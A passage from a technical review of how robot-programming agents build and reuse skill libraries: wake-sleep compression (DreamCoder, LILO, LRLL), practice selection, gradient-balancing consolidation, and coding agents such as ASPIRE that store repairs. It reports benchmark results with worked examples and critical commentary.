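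The evidence that choosing practice tasks well helps is strongest for CaP-Agent0, where random practice added 1.5 points and chosen practice added 9.1. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from chosen practice came from the suite that varies objects. When the spatial arrangement varied, chosen practice helped little, and random practice did better overall there. With RATs, the six-point advantage over random practice could be due to chance, because Zhang and colleagues ran only 300 trials per condition.

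In MolmoSpaces, the chosen practice raised CaP-Agent0's average from 21.0% to 25.8%, but the results were also uneven. Success at closing things rose from 36% to 62%, while success at picking things up fell from 23% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues warn that a stored skill can make results worse when it doesn't suit the task. The formula also has no term for what people will later ask the robot to do. In one run, 29 of the 49 recorded tasks involved pulling or lifting, and only two involved placing an object on a surface.

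Practice also uses computing time that the agent could spend on the test itself. The 50 rounds used about 30 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), or half a million for each of the 60 test tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave CaP-Agent0 an equivalent number of extra tokens by letting it revise its program over 15 turns instead of 10. This raised its success rate from 23.2% to 26.0%, compared with 32.3% when it had the practised skills and 10 turns.

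That comparison favours practice, but the result depends on how many later tasks the practice tokens are spread across. CaP-Agent0 normally uses about 1.6 million tokens per task. If the robot had only six tasks to do afterwards, practice would add five million tokens to each.

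## Turning past programs into reusable functions: wake-sleep learning

RATs extracts functions from its programs as they succeed. Other systems first collect many successful programs, then look for code they share. These systems alternate between a wake phase, when the agent gathers experience by acting, and a sleep phase, when it compresses this experience into reusable skills. A function based on several programs is less likely to contain details that mattered only once, such as the colour of a particular block.

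### Choosing the library that makes programs short

The name comes from a 1995 algorithm that trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In the wake phase, the network summarises real data, such as images of handwritten digits, and learns to reconstruct the data from the summary. In the sleep phase, it generates made-up data from a summary and learns to recover that summary. The algorithm looks for summaries that describe the data in as few bits as possible, because a short description has to use regularities in the data.

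*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) applied this principle to programs. While awake, DreamCoder searches for a program that solves each task. Its sleep phase has two parts. During "abstraction", it looks for code that recurs in the solutions and adds it to the library as new functions. During "dreaming", it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need. Half of the training examples are past solutions, and half come from random programs that DreamCoder assembles from its library.

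The abstraction phase chooses the library that minimises

length of the library + total length of the solved programs, rewritten with the library

Both terms are necessary. Minimizing only the size of the programs would store every complete solution in the library and reduce each program to a single call, while minimizing only the size of the library would leave it empty.

Suppose a robot has solved three tasks with these programs:

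```
find(peg)     turn_to(peg)     approach(peg)     grasp(peg)     lift(peg)     insert_in(hole)
find(cup)     turn_to(cup)     approach(cup)     grasp(cup)     lift(cup)     place_on(tray)
find(sponge)  turn_to(sponge)  approach(sponge)  grasp(sponge)  lift(sponge)  hand_to(person)
```

If each function name and each object counts as one token, each program has 12 tokens, and the three programs have 36 in total. Their first five calls are the same except for the object, so those calls can become a function, pick_up(x), with a body of 10 tokens. The first program is then pick_up(peg) and insert_in(hole), which is 4 tokens. The function body and the three shortened programs take 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 tokens instead of 36.

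With n such programs, the function saves 8n − 10 tokens. It adds two tokens if only one program uses it, but saves six with two programs and 14 with three. DreamCoder measures length in bits and assigns fewer bits to functions that are likely to be used often, but the trade-off is the same.

Short programs are also easier to find. Ellis and colleagues estimate that search difficulty grows roughly as breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. With ten functions to choose from, there are a million sequences of six calls. With pick_up as an eleventh function, the robot needs only two calls, and there are 121 sequences of that length. Each new function adds an option at every step, but DreamCoder's neural network compensates by ruling out unlikely functions.

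DreamCoder can also find shared structure in programs that look different. One of its solutions doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted one from every number. DreamCoder rewrote both into equivalent forms that shared a function for applying any operation to each item of a list. This example had about 10^14 possible rewritings, so the system needs a compact way to represent them all at once.

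The functions DreamCoder learns build on one another. For sorting lists, it first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest. The final sorting program has five function calls, compared with 32 when written only in the original functions. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the longer version by trying every possibility would take more than 10^72 years.

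On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, given ten minutes per problem. In a task closer to robotics, it wrote programs for a simulated hand that copied towers of blocks, and learned functions for arches, staircases and bridges. It solved nearly all the held-out towers, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%. It also solved more tasks than versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them, which is a reason to prefer extracted functions to a library of complete programs like Voyager's. DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library had more layers of functions (a correlation of 0.79), while the number of functions was a weaker predictor.

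### Adding a language model and readable names

DreamCoder starts without the knowledge that a human programmer would bring, and it can need more than two months of processor time to learn a single domain. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, therefore added a language model. Their system repeats three steps:

1. A language model reads a description of each task and writes programs for it. A conventional search, like DreamCoder's, tries to solve the tasks as well.
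2. Stitch, a compression program, finds functions that shorten the solutions. It runs at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder's method, so LILO can rebuild its whole library in every round and drop functions that no longer help.
3. A language model gives each function a name and a short description, based on examples of its use.

In string editing, for example, Stitch extracted an expression that matches a, e, i, o or u. The language model named it vowel_regex, and LILO could then define a consonant as anything that doesn't match it.

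The names turned out to matter. Stitch labels its functions with numbers, such as fn_42, and the language model used these badly. Grand and colleagues measured the share of test tasks that each version solved, averaged over three runs:

| Version | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model, library without names | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
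| Language model, library with names | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Full LILO: language model, search, library with names | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Names and descriptions recovered part of the loss in two domains, but without the search, a library still didn't improve the language model's results. Some of the descriptions were wrong. For example, one function for drawing polygons was described as doubling the length of each side, when the length was constant.

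Full LILO had the highest average in every domain, but the version with search and no library had most of the same advantage over the plain language model. The gap between these two versions was sizeable only in drawing, where LILO's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

The library helped the conventional search much more than it helped the language model. When Grand and colleagues turned off the language model and searched with LILO's finished library, the share of tasks solved rose from 22% to 64% in string editing, from 29% to 93% for questions about scenes and from 1% to 41% in drawing. A search that builds programs piece by piece depends on short solutions, whereas a language model can write a long program in one go, so shortening it helps less. The language model was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and today's models need even less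 help with long programs.

### How LRLL gathers experience

*Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (LRLL; Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) applies the wake-sleep cycle to robot programs. The robot starts with a few primitives: moving an arm to a position, opening and closing the gripper, and two vision models that find objects from a description and recognise their attributes. A teacher then guides the robot through a series of cycles, choosing tasks for each cycle that the robot can do by building on what it already knows.

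The wake phase works like this:

1. The teacher provides a few demonstrations and some hints about what to learn. Each demonstration consists of an instruction, a program that carries it out (the policy code), and a second program that checks whether it worked (the success code). LRLL stores them in its memory.
2. A language model reads the demonstrations, the hints, the names of the objects on the table, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It then proposes new tasks. One request asks it to combine elements of the demonstrations, and another asks for variations, such as a different colour or direction.
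3. For each proposed task, LRLL retrieves similar examples from memory and puts them in the prompt. The language model writes the policy code in one call and the success code in another.
4. The simulator runs the policy code, and the success code checks the result. If the task succeeded, LRLL stores the instruction and both programs in memory. It also saves them in a replay buffer, along with the exact starting state.
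5. LRLL repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a fixed limit or the language model decides that it has covered the hints.

The success code can read privileged state, such as exact object positions and whether two objects are touching. The policy code has to rely on the vision models, so the skills it produces can run on a real robot.

In step 3, the same language model writes both the program and its test, a setup Li and colleagues describe as common for model-written checks. Agentic Skill Discovery needed a second judge to catch wrong tests, but LRLL has none. LRLL's prompts do include success code from similar tasks, some of it written by the teacher, which should make wrong tests less likely.

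### Choosing examples for the prompt

LRLL converts every stored instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar two instructions are. If it simply retrieved the most similar examples, the prompt might fill up with near-copies. LRLL therefore picks examples one at a time, and each time chooses the stored example i with the highest score:

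score(i) = λ [ cos(zᵢ, z_q) − (1 − λ) max cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) ]

Here z_q and zᵢ are the embeddings of the new instruction and the candidate, and cos is the similarity between two embeddings. The maximum is over the examples j that LRLL has already picked, so a candidate scores lower if it resembles one of them. A smaller λ makes this penalty larger.

Suppose the new instruction is "put the red block in the green bowl", λ is 0.5, and LRLL has already picked "put the blue block in the green bowl". These are invented similarities for two other candidates:

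| Candidate | Similarity to the new instruction | Similarity to the example already picked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the yellow block in the green bowl | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.49) = 0.225 |
| Put the red block left of the bowl | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.250 |

LRLL picks the second candidate because the first, though more similar to the new instruction, adds almost nothing to what the prompt already contains.

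Retrieval also depends on the quality of the embeddings. The smaller embedding models that Tziafas and Kasaei tried tended to retrieve instructions that mentioned the same object, even if the task was different.

### How LRLL turns experience into functions

During the sleep phase, LRLL first converts the policy code of each new experience into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. It groups programs whose trees are identical apart from the names of variables and the values of constants. These three invented programs would form one cluster:

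```
# Move 5 cm to the right of the red block
p = find("red block")
move_to(p[0] + 0.05, p[1], p[2])

# Move 10 cm to the right of the green bowl
bowl = find("green bowl")
move_to(bowl[0] + 0.10, bowl[1], bowl[2])

# Move a hand's width to the right of the yellow block
q = find("yellow block")
move_to(q[0] + 0.08, q[1], q[2])
```

A program for moving 10 centimetres behind the bowl would add the distance to the second coordinate instead of the first. Its tree is different, so it would go into another cluster, although a person might see both movements as the same skill in different directions.

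LRLL gives each cluster to the language model, which writes a function that keeps the shared logic and turns the differences into arguments. In a second round, the model moves any repeated routine code into separate functions. It also writes a description of each function and rewrites the examples to use it. For this cluster, the result might be:

```
def move_right_of(name, distance):
    """Move the gripper a given distance to the right of an object."""
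    p = find(name)
    move_to(p[0] + distance, p[1], p[2])

move_right_of("red block", 0.05)
```

LRLL then tests which examples it still needs in memory. It clears the cycle's explored tasks from memory, keeps only the rewritten demonstrations, and attempts every task in the replay buffer again from its saved starting state. It adds a rewritten example to memory only if the robot now fails at a task it had completed before.

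Suppose the teacher's demonstration used the red block. With that example and the new function in the prompt, the language model can probably write the call for the green bowl, so LRLL doesn't need to store that program. But the model might use the wrong distance for a hand's width. If the attempt fails, LRLL stores the call with 0.08 as an example for later.

Tziafas and Kasaei describe the remaining examples as the minimum needed to match the robot's performance in the wake phase. But the procedure doesn't guarantee a minimum, because an example that LRLL adds early may become unnecessary once it has added others. The replay is also a weak test of the functions, because a failed replay adds an example to memory without removing the function, and because the replay starts from the same states the robot started from when it gathered its experience, not from held-out seeds.

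Unlike DreamCoder, LRLL also does not check whether new functions reduce the total length of the library and the programs. It writes functions for every cluster. The language model can use its knowledge of programming to choose sensible arguments, but nothing in the procedure prevents the library from filling up with functions that the robot rarely uses.

### Results on tabletop tasks

Tziafas and Kasaei tested LRLL with GPT-3.5 on 41 types of simulated tabletop task, divided into four cycles. The robot first learned to move precisely relative to objects, then to answer visual questions such as those that require counting, then to pick and place objects, and finally to rearrange several objects. A program acted as the teacher and took its demonstrations from templates. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different random seeds.

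The main comparison was with static prompting, in the style of *Code as Policies*. This method received the same demonstrations but kept adding them to one fixed prompt, without exploring or writing new functions for its library. Each instruction had ten trials. Both methods succeeded in every trial of the first cycle, spatial coordination, so the table shows the other three cycles and the average of all four:

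| Cycle | Familiar tasks: static | Familiar tasks: LRLL | New attributes: static | New attributes: LRLL | New instructions: static | New instructions: LRLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 90.0% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Object manipulation | 95.0% | 98.1% | 94.1% | 98.9% | 80.0% | 90.4% |
| Rearrangement | 93.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% | 95.4% | 60.6% | 70.9% |
| Average of all four cycles | 94.5% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 76.8% | 86.6% |

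LRLL's advantage was small on familiar tasks and largest on new instructions, where it averaged 86.6% compared with 76.8%. In later cycles, static prompting often produced code that wouldn't run. As its prompt grew, the language model ignored early examples or used variables that didn't exist. Tziafas and Kasaei also trained CLIPort, a neural network that learns directly from demonstrations, on 1,000 of them for each type of task. CLIPort could attempt only the last two cycles, where it averaged 84.5% on familiar tasks but 2.2% on new instructions.

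The second experiment tested transfer between cycles and removed parts of LRLL. The forward-transfer test used new combinations of tasks from the current cycle and earlier ones, and the backward-transfer test used the previous cycle's combinations:

| Method and test | Spatial coordination | Visual reasoning | Object manipulation | Rearrangement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static prompting, forward | 100.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 45.7% | 65.1% |
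| Static prompting, backward | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 78.9% |
| LRLL without exploration, forward | 68.7% | 40.0% | 46.6% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| LRLL without exploration, backward | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.4% | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| LRLL without sleep, forward | 100.0% | 80.0% | 78.4% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| LRLL without sleep, backward | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| LRLL, forward | 100.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 70.2% | 86.1% |
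| LRLL, backward | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 93.5% |

The paper reports an average forward transfer of 88.1% for LRLL, but its scores for the four cycles average about 86.1%, which is the figure used in this table. The paper's other averages are within 0.2 percentage points of those calculated from the scores in their rows.

Exploration contributed more than sleep. Without exploration, average forward transfer fell to 51.3%, below static prompting. With only one demonstration of each task, the language model usually turned each instruction into its own function and could not identify which parts should vary. With exploration and retrieval but no sleep, the average was 80.6%, about 15 points above static prompting. Sleep added five or six points, all in the last two cycles. The gain was largest in object manipulation, where success rose from 78.4% to 94.0%.

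LRLL's backward scores in the last three cycles are 100.0%, 80.0% and 94.0%, each equal to its forward score from the cycle before. The same is true of static prompting and of LRLL without sleep. The robot therefore did as well on these tasks after another cycle as it had at first, but the later skills did not improve its performance on them. Steady performance is what one would expect when the language model doesn't change and new functions don't overwrite old ones.

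LRLL's backward average is higher than its forward average because it leaves out the final forward score of 70.2%, the lowest of the four. The backward average also includes a score of 100.0% for the first cycle, which has no previous cycle. Since each test goes back only one cycle, we can't tell from the results whether the robot could still do the first cycle's tasks after the fourth.

Sleep also cut the memory needed for the embeddings of stored experiences by a factor of eight. Afterward, LRLL needed fewer examples in each prompt, and the examples were shorter because they called functions instead of spelling out each step, so each request to GPT-3.5 cost less.

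Tziafas and Kasaei repeated the four cycles in another simulator for a robot with two UR5e arms, and ran the resulting skills on the real robot. The robot's tasks involved 12 household objects, such as fruit, soda cans and juice boxes. It could carry out long rearrangement tasks without further training, but the researchers gave no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliably the skills work on real hardware. Most errors came from collisions or from a vision model misidentifying an object.

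LRLL's advantage over static prompting might be smaller today, because current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably make fewer of the coding errors that held static prompting back. LRLL's skills are limited to what its primitives can express, so it could learn to move a peg to a hole but not to make the small corrections needed to push it in. Tziafas and Kasaei suggest teaching such skills with video or by guiding the arm by hand.

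### When shorter programs don't work better

*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) is a more recent test of compression in robot programming. The system is for people without programming experience who want to control a simulated care robot. A language model turns each request into a list of calls to five primitives, such as moving to an object or grasping it. A second language model evaluates the program and can send it back for changes up to five times. The robot runs the program once it has passed both this evaluation and a syntax check.

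After every accepted program, Stitch searches the full history for repeated sequences of calls and converts up to ten of them into new functions, which Woods and Seifi call macros. A language model names and describes each macro, as in LILO. Before a program runs, SkillComposer expands the macros back into primitives, so macros change how the language model writes programs but not what the robot can do.

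Woods and Seifi tested the system with 40 instructions, each in five runs. All the scores below include the evaluator:

| Type of task | Success without macros | Success with macros | Calls without macros | Calls with macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple object manipulation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.76 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Several steps | 1.00 | 0.96 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Planning towards a goal | 0.68 | 0.76 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
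| Interaction with a person | 0.94 | 0.86 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Interaction in several steps | 0.98 | 1.00 | 10.4 | 5.5 |

Macros roughly halved the length of the longest programs but did little to improve success. In spatial reasoning, which included instructions such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, success fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The standard deviations were 0.43 and 0.42, and the category contained only a few instructions, so a small number of instructions could account for much of the fall. The gain in planning, from 0.68 to 0.76, is also small compared with the spread of the results.

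Woods and Seifi don't explain the fall in spatial reasoning. Stitch chooses macros that shorten past programs, but these may not suit the next task. A macro for moving and placing an object, for example, might lead the language model to skip calculating an exact position. SkillComposer's evaluator could also accept faulty programs, because it judges each program before the robot runs it. Stitch can still learn macros from an accepted program that later fails in the simulator.

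Twelve people with little or no programming experience also compared SkillComposer with a language model that had neither the evaluator nor macros. With SkillComposer, 92% succeeded in rearranging the objects, against 50% with the simpler system, and they needed about two prompts instead of six. Eleven of the 12 preferred SkillComposer. But most of this benefit may have come from the evaluator. In the tests with fixed instructions, adding the evaluator to the basic language model raised success in multi-step tasks from 0.32 to 1.00, while adding only macros left it at 0.32.

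### Consolidating skills in a single network

A code library can store skills as separate functions, but a single neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training it on a new skill can damage the old ones. LEAGUE avoids this problem by training a separate network for each operator. *When Robots Sleep* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and Trivedi, 2026) presents Sleeping Robots, which keeps one network and uses a sleep phase to repair the damage. The method is designed for robots that can no longer access their earlier training tasks or recordings, and it doesn't use a language model.

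In the wake phase, the robot learns one new skill, for example by reinforcement learning with SAC. The system then saves a "frozen memory" of that skill. The memory consists of 1,000 states from late in training and a copy of the critic, a network that estimates how good an action is in a given state. The system doesn't save the actions, rewards or sequences of movements.

In the sleep phase, the robot stops acting. For each skill, the shared network proposes actions for the saved states, and the frozen critic rates them. From these ratings, the system calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights to improve that skill. The gradients for different skills may conflict. The system scales each one to length 1, giving ĝ₁ to ĝₖ, and combines them into a direction g = α₁ĝ₁ + … + αₖĝₖ. The weights α are positive or zero and add up to 1, and the system chooses them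 to maximise

log(ĝ₁ · g) + … + log(ĝₖ · g)

Each product ĝᵢ · g measures how well the combined direction agrees with what skill i needs. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying these values, so a direction that agrees poorly with one skill scores badly. With two skills, agreement of 0.5 with each gives 0.25, while 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other gives 0.09. The method comes from the Nash bargaining solution in game theory.

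Jayasinghe and colleagues argue that average success can hide a problem they call skill-coupling collapse, in which a robot still succeeds at some individual skills but is no longer reliable across related ones. To measure it, they choose pairs of related skills before training, take the lower success rate in each pair, and average these rates to get pairwise reliability. If a robot succeeds at opening doors 90% of the time and drawers 10%, its average success is 50%, but its pairwise reliability is 10%.

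Sleeping Robots trained a simulated arm on five skills in a row: reaching, opening a door, opening a drawer, closing a window and pressing a button. After all five, its method succeeded in 57.8% of trials, compared with 35.3% for the best of nine other methods. Its pairwise reliability was 24.5%, compared with 12.3%. In a single training run without the sleep phase, success fell to 20.4% and pairwise reliability to zero, about what a robot would score if it remembered only one of the five skills. Simply averaging the gradients gave 33.6% success, so how they are combined seems to matter.

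The robot still forgot a good deal. Its backward transfer was −0.28, where negative values mean performance on earlier skills got worse. With eight skills instead of five, average success fell to 40.1%. Another method, PCGrad, had slightly positive backward transfer but succeeded in only 23.7% of trials. A robot that never learned its earlier skills well has little to forget, so backward transfer should be read alongside the success rate.

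The advantage was smaller in a simulation of surgical stitching, where the robot learned from demonstrations and camera images. Sleeping Robots succeeded in 41.0% of trials, compared with 37.0% for a robot that learned the five steps one after another, though the latter had slightly better pairwise reliability (12.9% versus 11.7%). A robot that trained on all five steps together succeeded in 51.0%.

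A planner also needs to know whether a robot can move from one skill to the next, which pairwise reliability doesn't measure. Jayasinghe and colleagues calculate it from separate tests of each skill, so a robot could score well and still fail between skills, as the humanoid at the door did.

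## Coding agents that store repairs and lessons

LRLL builds its functions only from programs that worked, so it doesn't record why others failed or how to fix them. In 2026, researchers began to let general-purpose coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, program robots the way they write ordinary software. The agent writes a program, runs it, looks for the cause of any failure, edits the code and tries again. In *Act–Observe–Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model sees images and a record of the outcome between trials, then writes a completely new controller. In NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, coding agents improve trained policies on physical robots, with 99% success on dexterous tasks. ASPIRE also saves what its agents learn from failures, so that agents working on other tasks can use it.

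### How ASPIRE repairs a program

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each task to a separate coding agent, called an actor. A coordinator chooses the tasks and controls the shared skill library. The actors don't see one another's conversations or recordings, so a lesson from one task can reach another only through the library.

To repair a program, an actor has to find which part failed. ASPIRE therefore records a trace of every perception, planning and control call. The trace contains the function's name, its inputs and outputs, any error, and camera images from just before and after the call. The actor opens only the parts that seem relevant.

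In one household simulation, the robot saw a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to drive up to it. The trace showed that the camera software had located the radio correctly, but the navigation function kept returning a planning error. The actor checked the target positions and found them within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, inside the margin the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. It left the perception and grasping code alone and wrote a routine that tries other directions of approach. The robot then picked up the radio.

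ASPIRE stores the general repair instead of the whole program. For the radio, the library entry looks roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure | The planner keeps rejecting navigation targets near an obstacle |
| When to apply | The targets lie inside the obstacle's safety margin |
| Repair | Approach the object from another direction, then locate it again and grasp it |
| Code sketch (optional) | A routine that samples targets around the object |
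| Origin | The source task, the seeds used to develop the repair, and the held-out result |

Before the entry goes into the library, a fresh agent, the verifier, has to solve the source task on some of the same seeds using only the proposed text. The coordinator adds the entry if the verifier reproduces the success and the repair uses only permitted functions. This test shows that a second agent can use the entry, but not that the entry helps with any other task.

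An actor can also get stuck patching a strategy that will never work. ASPIRE then uses evolutionary search. In each round, the actor studies the three best programs so far and the traces of their failures, then writes several new ones. The search stops when a program does well enough on the debugging seeds or the rounds run out. When the task was to push a plate to a stove, a single round raised success on held-out seeds from 0% to 80%. When the task was to put a bowl on a plate, the held-out success of each round's best program fell from 60% to 18%, then rose to 86% in the next round. The search ranks programs on only 15 debugging seeds, and results on those can be a poor guide to results on other seeds.

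### What each part contributed

Lu, Wu and colleagues tested ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 on 60 LIBERO-PRO tasks, with 50 held-out seeds per task. Average success was 14% when the model only wrote a program after reading 15 examples. It was 62% with the execution engine and the skill library, and evolutionary search raised it to 72%. Lu, Wu and colleagues credit the engine with the first increase, but the version that scored 62% also had the library, so Li and colleagues treat the gain as the joint effect of both. CaP-Agent0 scored 18% on the same tasks, though it wrote a new program for each trial and could not practise the task beforehand.

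The last ten-point gain might have been larger with a better choice of programs. After the search, ASPIRE ran the searched program and the earlier repaired one on another 15 seeds to decide which to keep. For one task, it kept a program that succeeded on 8% of held-out seeds, although the search had found one that succeeded on 84%.

Newer models need much less help. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached 96–99% on the 60 tasks without any search, and search then added at most two points in any suite. The value of the library is also less clear with these models. On ten tasks with moved objects, there are results both for runs that started with an empty library and for runs that carried a library from task to task:

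| Model | Success, empty library | Success, library carried over | Cost per task, empty library | Cost per task, library carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 97.0% | $60 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 97.0% | $18 | $13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 97.0% | $35 | $14 |

Runs with the library had lower costs for all three models and higher success rates for two. But these were separate runs, and results can differ a lot between runs. In three runs with Opus 4.6, each starting from an empty library, the average success rate stayed between 59% and 67%, but the success rate for opening a middle drawer was 0%, 100% and 0%.

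ASPIRE can also retry tasks it attempted before it had learned much. After Opus 5 had worked through 20 long tasks, the coordinator reran five low-scoring ones with the complete library. The success rate across all 20 tasks rose from 74.6% to 82.2%, and two drawer tasks went from 0% to 52% and 72%. The reruns also gave the actors more time to debug, and there was no rerun without the library for comparison.

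### New tasks, and tasks that got worse

The clearest evidence for the library comes from tasks on which the agent could not debug at all. ASPIRE built a library from up to 90 short LIBERO tasks. Opus 4.6 then wrote one program for each of 20 unseen long tasks, and Lu, Wu and colleagues ran each program on 50 seeds. The first row of this table is the average, and the others show how unevenly individual tasks responded:

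| Long task | Empty library | 25 source tasks | 50 source tasks | 90 source tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 4.7% | 13.7% | 21.5% | 30.5% |
| Stove and moka pot, changed instruction | 0% | 2% | 68% | 26% |
| Stove and moka pot, moved objects | 0% | 30% | 84% | 100% |
| Soup and tomato sauce, changed instruction | 78% | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| Mugs on two plates, changed instruction | 16% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
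| Cream cheese and butter, moved objects | 0% | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The average rose at every step. But as the library grew from 50 to 90 source tasks, success fell on eight of the 20 long tasks, rose on seven and stayed the same on five. The largest drop, from 68% to 26%, was on the stove task with a changed instruction. Most of the overall gain came from three tasks that improved by more than 50 points each.

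The scores may have fallen because newer entries led the model to a worse approach. NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, the project's website, warns that entries may become outdated, redundant, too specific or misleading as the library grows. The drops could also be due to chance, because each percentage describes one program, and a single bad decision in it can spoil most of the 50 trials. To tell these explanations apart, the model would have to write several programs for each task with each library. Further debugging brought the stove task from 26% back to 68%.

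### Using simulated repairs on a real robot

Lu, Wu and colleagues also took three library entries from simulation and gave them to GPT-5.5, which was programming a real robot with two arms and different control software. The agent still had to write and debug its own program. For each task, they counted the tokens it used before its first success, then ran the successful program 20 times:

| Task | Tokens without the entry | Tokens with the entry | Successes without | Successes with |
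|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.7 million | 5.1 million | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a soda can | 61.9 million | 6.6 million | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 334.9 million | 81.7 million | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Without the entry, the agent used up its budget on the drawer and never produced a working program. The savings are large, but each row compares just one program with another, so part of the difference could be luck. The researchers also picked an entry that matched each task, so the experiment tests whether a suitable entry helps but doesn't test finding one in a large library.

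In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with the same kind of robot, and recorded what it learned as text. It failed to solve the cube in the first episode and solved it in the next two. The average time per completed turn fell from 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3. All three episodes took place in one session, so the agent could draw on its earlier conversation as well as its written skills. A person gave it some guidance at the start and scrambled the cube each time.

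### Movements taken from video

ASPIRE can store a repair only after an agent has tried the task. *Uni-Skill* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead fills gaps in its skill library with recordings of other robots. A vision-language model cut 350 hours of demonstrations into more than 10,000 clips and described the skill in each one. The system sorted the clips under 1,659 skill descriptions, grouped by verb.

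When Uni-Skill's planner decides that its basic skills aren't enough, it writes a description of the missing skill and retrieves clips that match both the description and the scene. The system draws the gripper's path on the first image of each clip. Using these drawings as examples, a model marks a path on an image of the new scene, and the system converts that path into arm movements.

On ten simulated tasks outside the basic skills, such as closing a microwave and unplugging a charger, Uni-Skill succeeded in 41% of trials. MOKA, which also has a model mark movements on images, succeeded in 10%, and *Code as Policies* in 1%. The recordings gave Uni-Skill information about movement that the other two lacked. They were less useful for watering plants, where Uni-Skill succeeded in only 5% of trials. The labelling process never runs a clip's movement on a robot, so clips enter the library without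 the kind of test that ASPIRE's verifier performs.

### Guidance for one stage at a time

A long written skill can distract an agent with advice about steps it has already finished. *StateSkill-Agent* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each skill into stages. For picking up an object, these might be approaching, grasping and lifting. Each stage has a short text, a rule for when to move to another stage, and a set of weights (called a prior) for the types of action that suited that stage in earlier attempts. The model reads a stage's text only when it reaches that stage.

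If the model assigns a probability π(c) to each type of action c, and the stage's prior is p(c), the agent uses the combined probability

P(c) = π(c)p(c) / Σ π(c′)p(c′)

where the sum covers all types of action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper has just missed a cup and the model favours lifting over grasping, 0.6 to 0.4. If the prior for the grasping stage is 0.2 for lifting and 0.8 for grasping, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the probability of grasping rises to 0.73. The rule for leaving the stage provides a second safeguard, because it checks the feedback from the robot. In one recorded example, an agent without the skill missed its grasp and carried on with an empty gripper, while the agent with the skill noticed and tried again.

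Wei and colleagues tested this on 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to plan and a VLA to carry out the movements. The success rate was 15.3% without stored skills and 63.5% with them. Revising the skills after new successes and failures raised it to 68.4%. They kept a revision only if it improved success on separate validation seeds. Three other methods for storing written skills reached 24–32% with the same model, although their skill texts were about 9 to 21 times as long.

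The skills helped a stronger planner much less. With Qwen as the planner, StateSkill-Agent scored 68.4%, while Harness VLA, another system in which a language model directs a VLA, scored 25.8%. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 74.0% and 72.1%. GPT-5.5 also wrote the initial skills, so Qwen's improvement comes partly from a stronger model's knowledge as well as from the division into stages. On a real robot, the skills raised average success over five tasks from 60% to 76% with Qwen, and from 75% to 86% with GPT-5.5.

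### Code, text or both

*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for storing code. After each task, its system, RoboSkill, saves a package of written guidance, code that the agent ran, notes on failed attempts, and a full record of actions and observations. For example, an agent that kept missing a packet of cream cheese measured the table's exact height by lowering its gripper until it touched the surface. It could then store this procedure as a short program for later tasks.

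To test the value of the code, Xie, Chen and colleagues gave agents a package from the same task with and without its code. There were ten long LIBERO tasks and four new seeds for each. The table shows success at the first attempt and the average time per trial:

| Model | Success, no package | Success, text only | Success, text and code | Minutes, text only | Minutes, text and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
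| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 21.1 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 15.0% | 67.5% | 67.1 | 39.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 16.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 67.5% | 32.1 | 30.4 |

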